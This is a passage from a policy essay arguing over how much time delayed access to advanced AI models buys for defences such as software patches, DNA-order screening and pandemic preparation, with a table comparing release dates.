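The software companies need time to write patches. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives them 90 days before it publishes the details, which here means the start of April. Customers then have to install the patches, and many are slow. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, for flaws hackers were known to be exploiting, 85% of cases were still unpatched 30 days after a patch came out, 47% after 60 days, 20% after 180 days and 8% after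 a year.

Suppose the same model can also redesign a toxin so that DNA companies don't recognise an order for it. Microsoft researchers found such a weakness in screening software and described it in *Science* in 2025. They and their partners took about ten months to develop and distribute a fix, which still missed about 3% of the sequences most likely to work. Better software also doesn't help if a company doesn't screen its orders, and a law is needed to make every company screen them.

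The American attempt to widen screening began with an executive order in October 2023. Its rules applied only to buyers with federal funding and were due to take effect in April 2025, 18 months after the order. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them. Some laws take much longer, such as the EU's AI Act, which took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

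| Defence | If open models match on 1 May | If open models match on 1 August |
|---|---|---|
| Software patches | About 85% of cases still unpatched | Between 20% and 47% still unpatched |
| Better DNA screening software (10 months) | 6 months late | 3 months late |
| A screening rule (18 months) | 14 months late | 11 months late |

An extra three months would greatly reduce the number of unpatched systems but would not be enough for either biological defence. Governments would have to start work on both before anyone had demonstrated the dangerous ability, which is politically difficult because they would be spending money on a problem that did not yet exist.

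The example is optimistic in assuming that the developer recognises the danger on the first day. It may be too pessimistic about patching, because AI can also help write and test patches. Vetted access would let some organisations start this work before the public release. But publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. A hospital that can't turn off its scanners for an update may then be in more danger than before.

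Something similar happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. By mid-May the US Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to patch their systems and planned to move on to regional and then community banks, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, and the smallest, which probably needed the most help, would get it last. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that performed nearly as well as Mythos Preview in some tests.

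### Harms without a good defence

Toner's strategy works only if a defence can be built. A new contagious disease is the hardest case. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first widely tested vaccines won approval that December. This was the fastest vaccine development in history, but it still took longer than the seven-month window in the example. Most people then waited months more for a dose.

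Governments can prepare for an outbreak without knowing which pathogen will cause it. Cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks and regular testing of sewage would help against many pathogens, including natural ones, so they are worth having whatever happens with AI. But these measures would not reduce deaths to near zero, and no government has put them in place on the scale that a deliberately released pathogen would demand. Until that changes, there is a strong case for withholding the models most useful for making such a pathogen, even if only for a few months.

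An airport can buy equipment that jams or shoots down drones, but a country can't protect every market and bus queue. Delaying wider access would give police time to protect the most likely targets, but a determined attacker could choose another. Each attack would do much less damage than a pandemic, so governments might reasonably accept more of this risk.

The argument for preparation is weakest when the threat is a repressive state, because it assumes that a government will use the extra months to protect its people. A repressive government can use them to install more cameras and ban the tools that people would use to protect themselves. Outsiders can help a little, for example by patching phones against spyware or offering encrypted messaging, but these measures don't protect a protester in Shanghai from face recognition. Exiles benefit more from such help because they live beyond the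 reach of the police.
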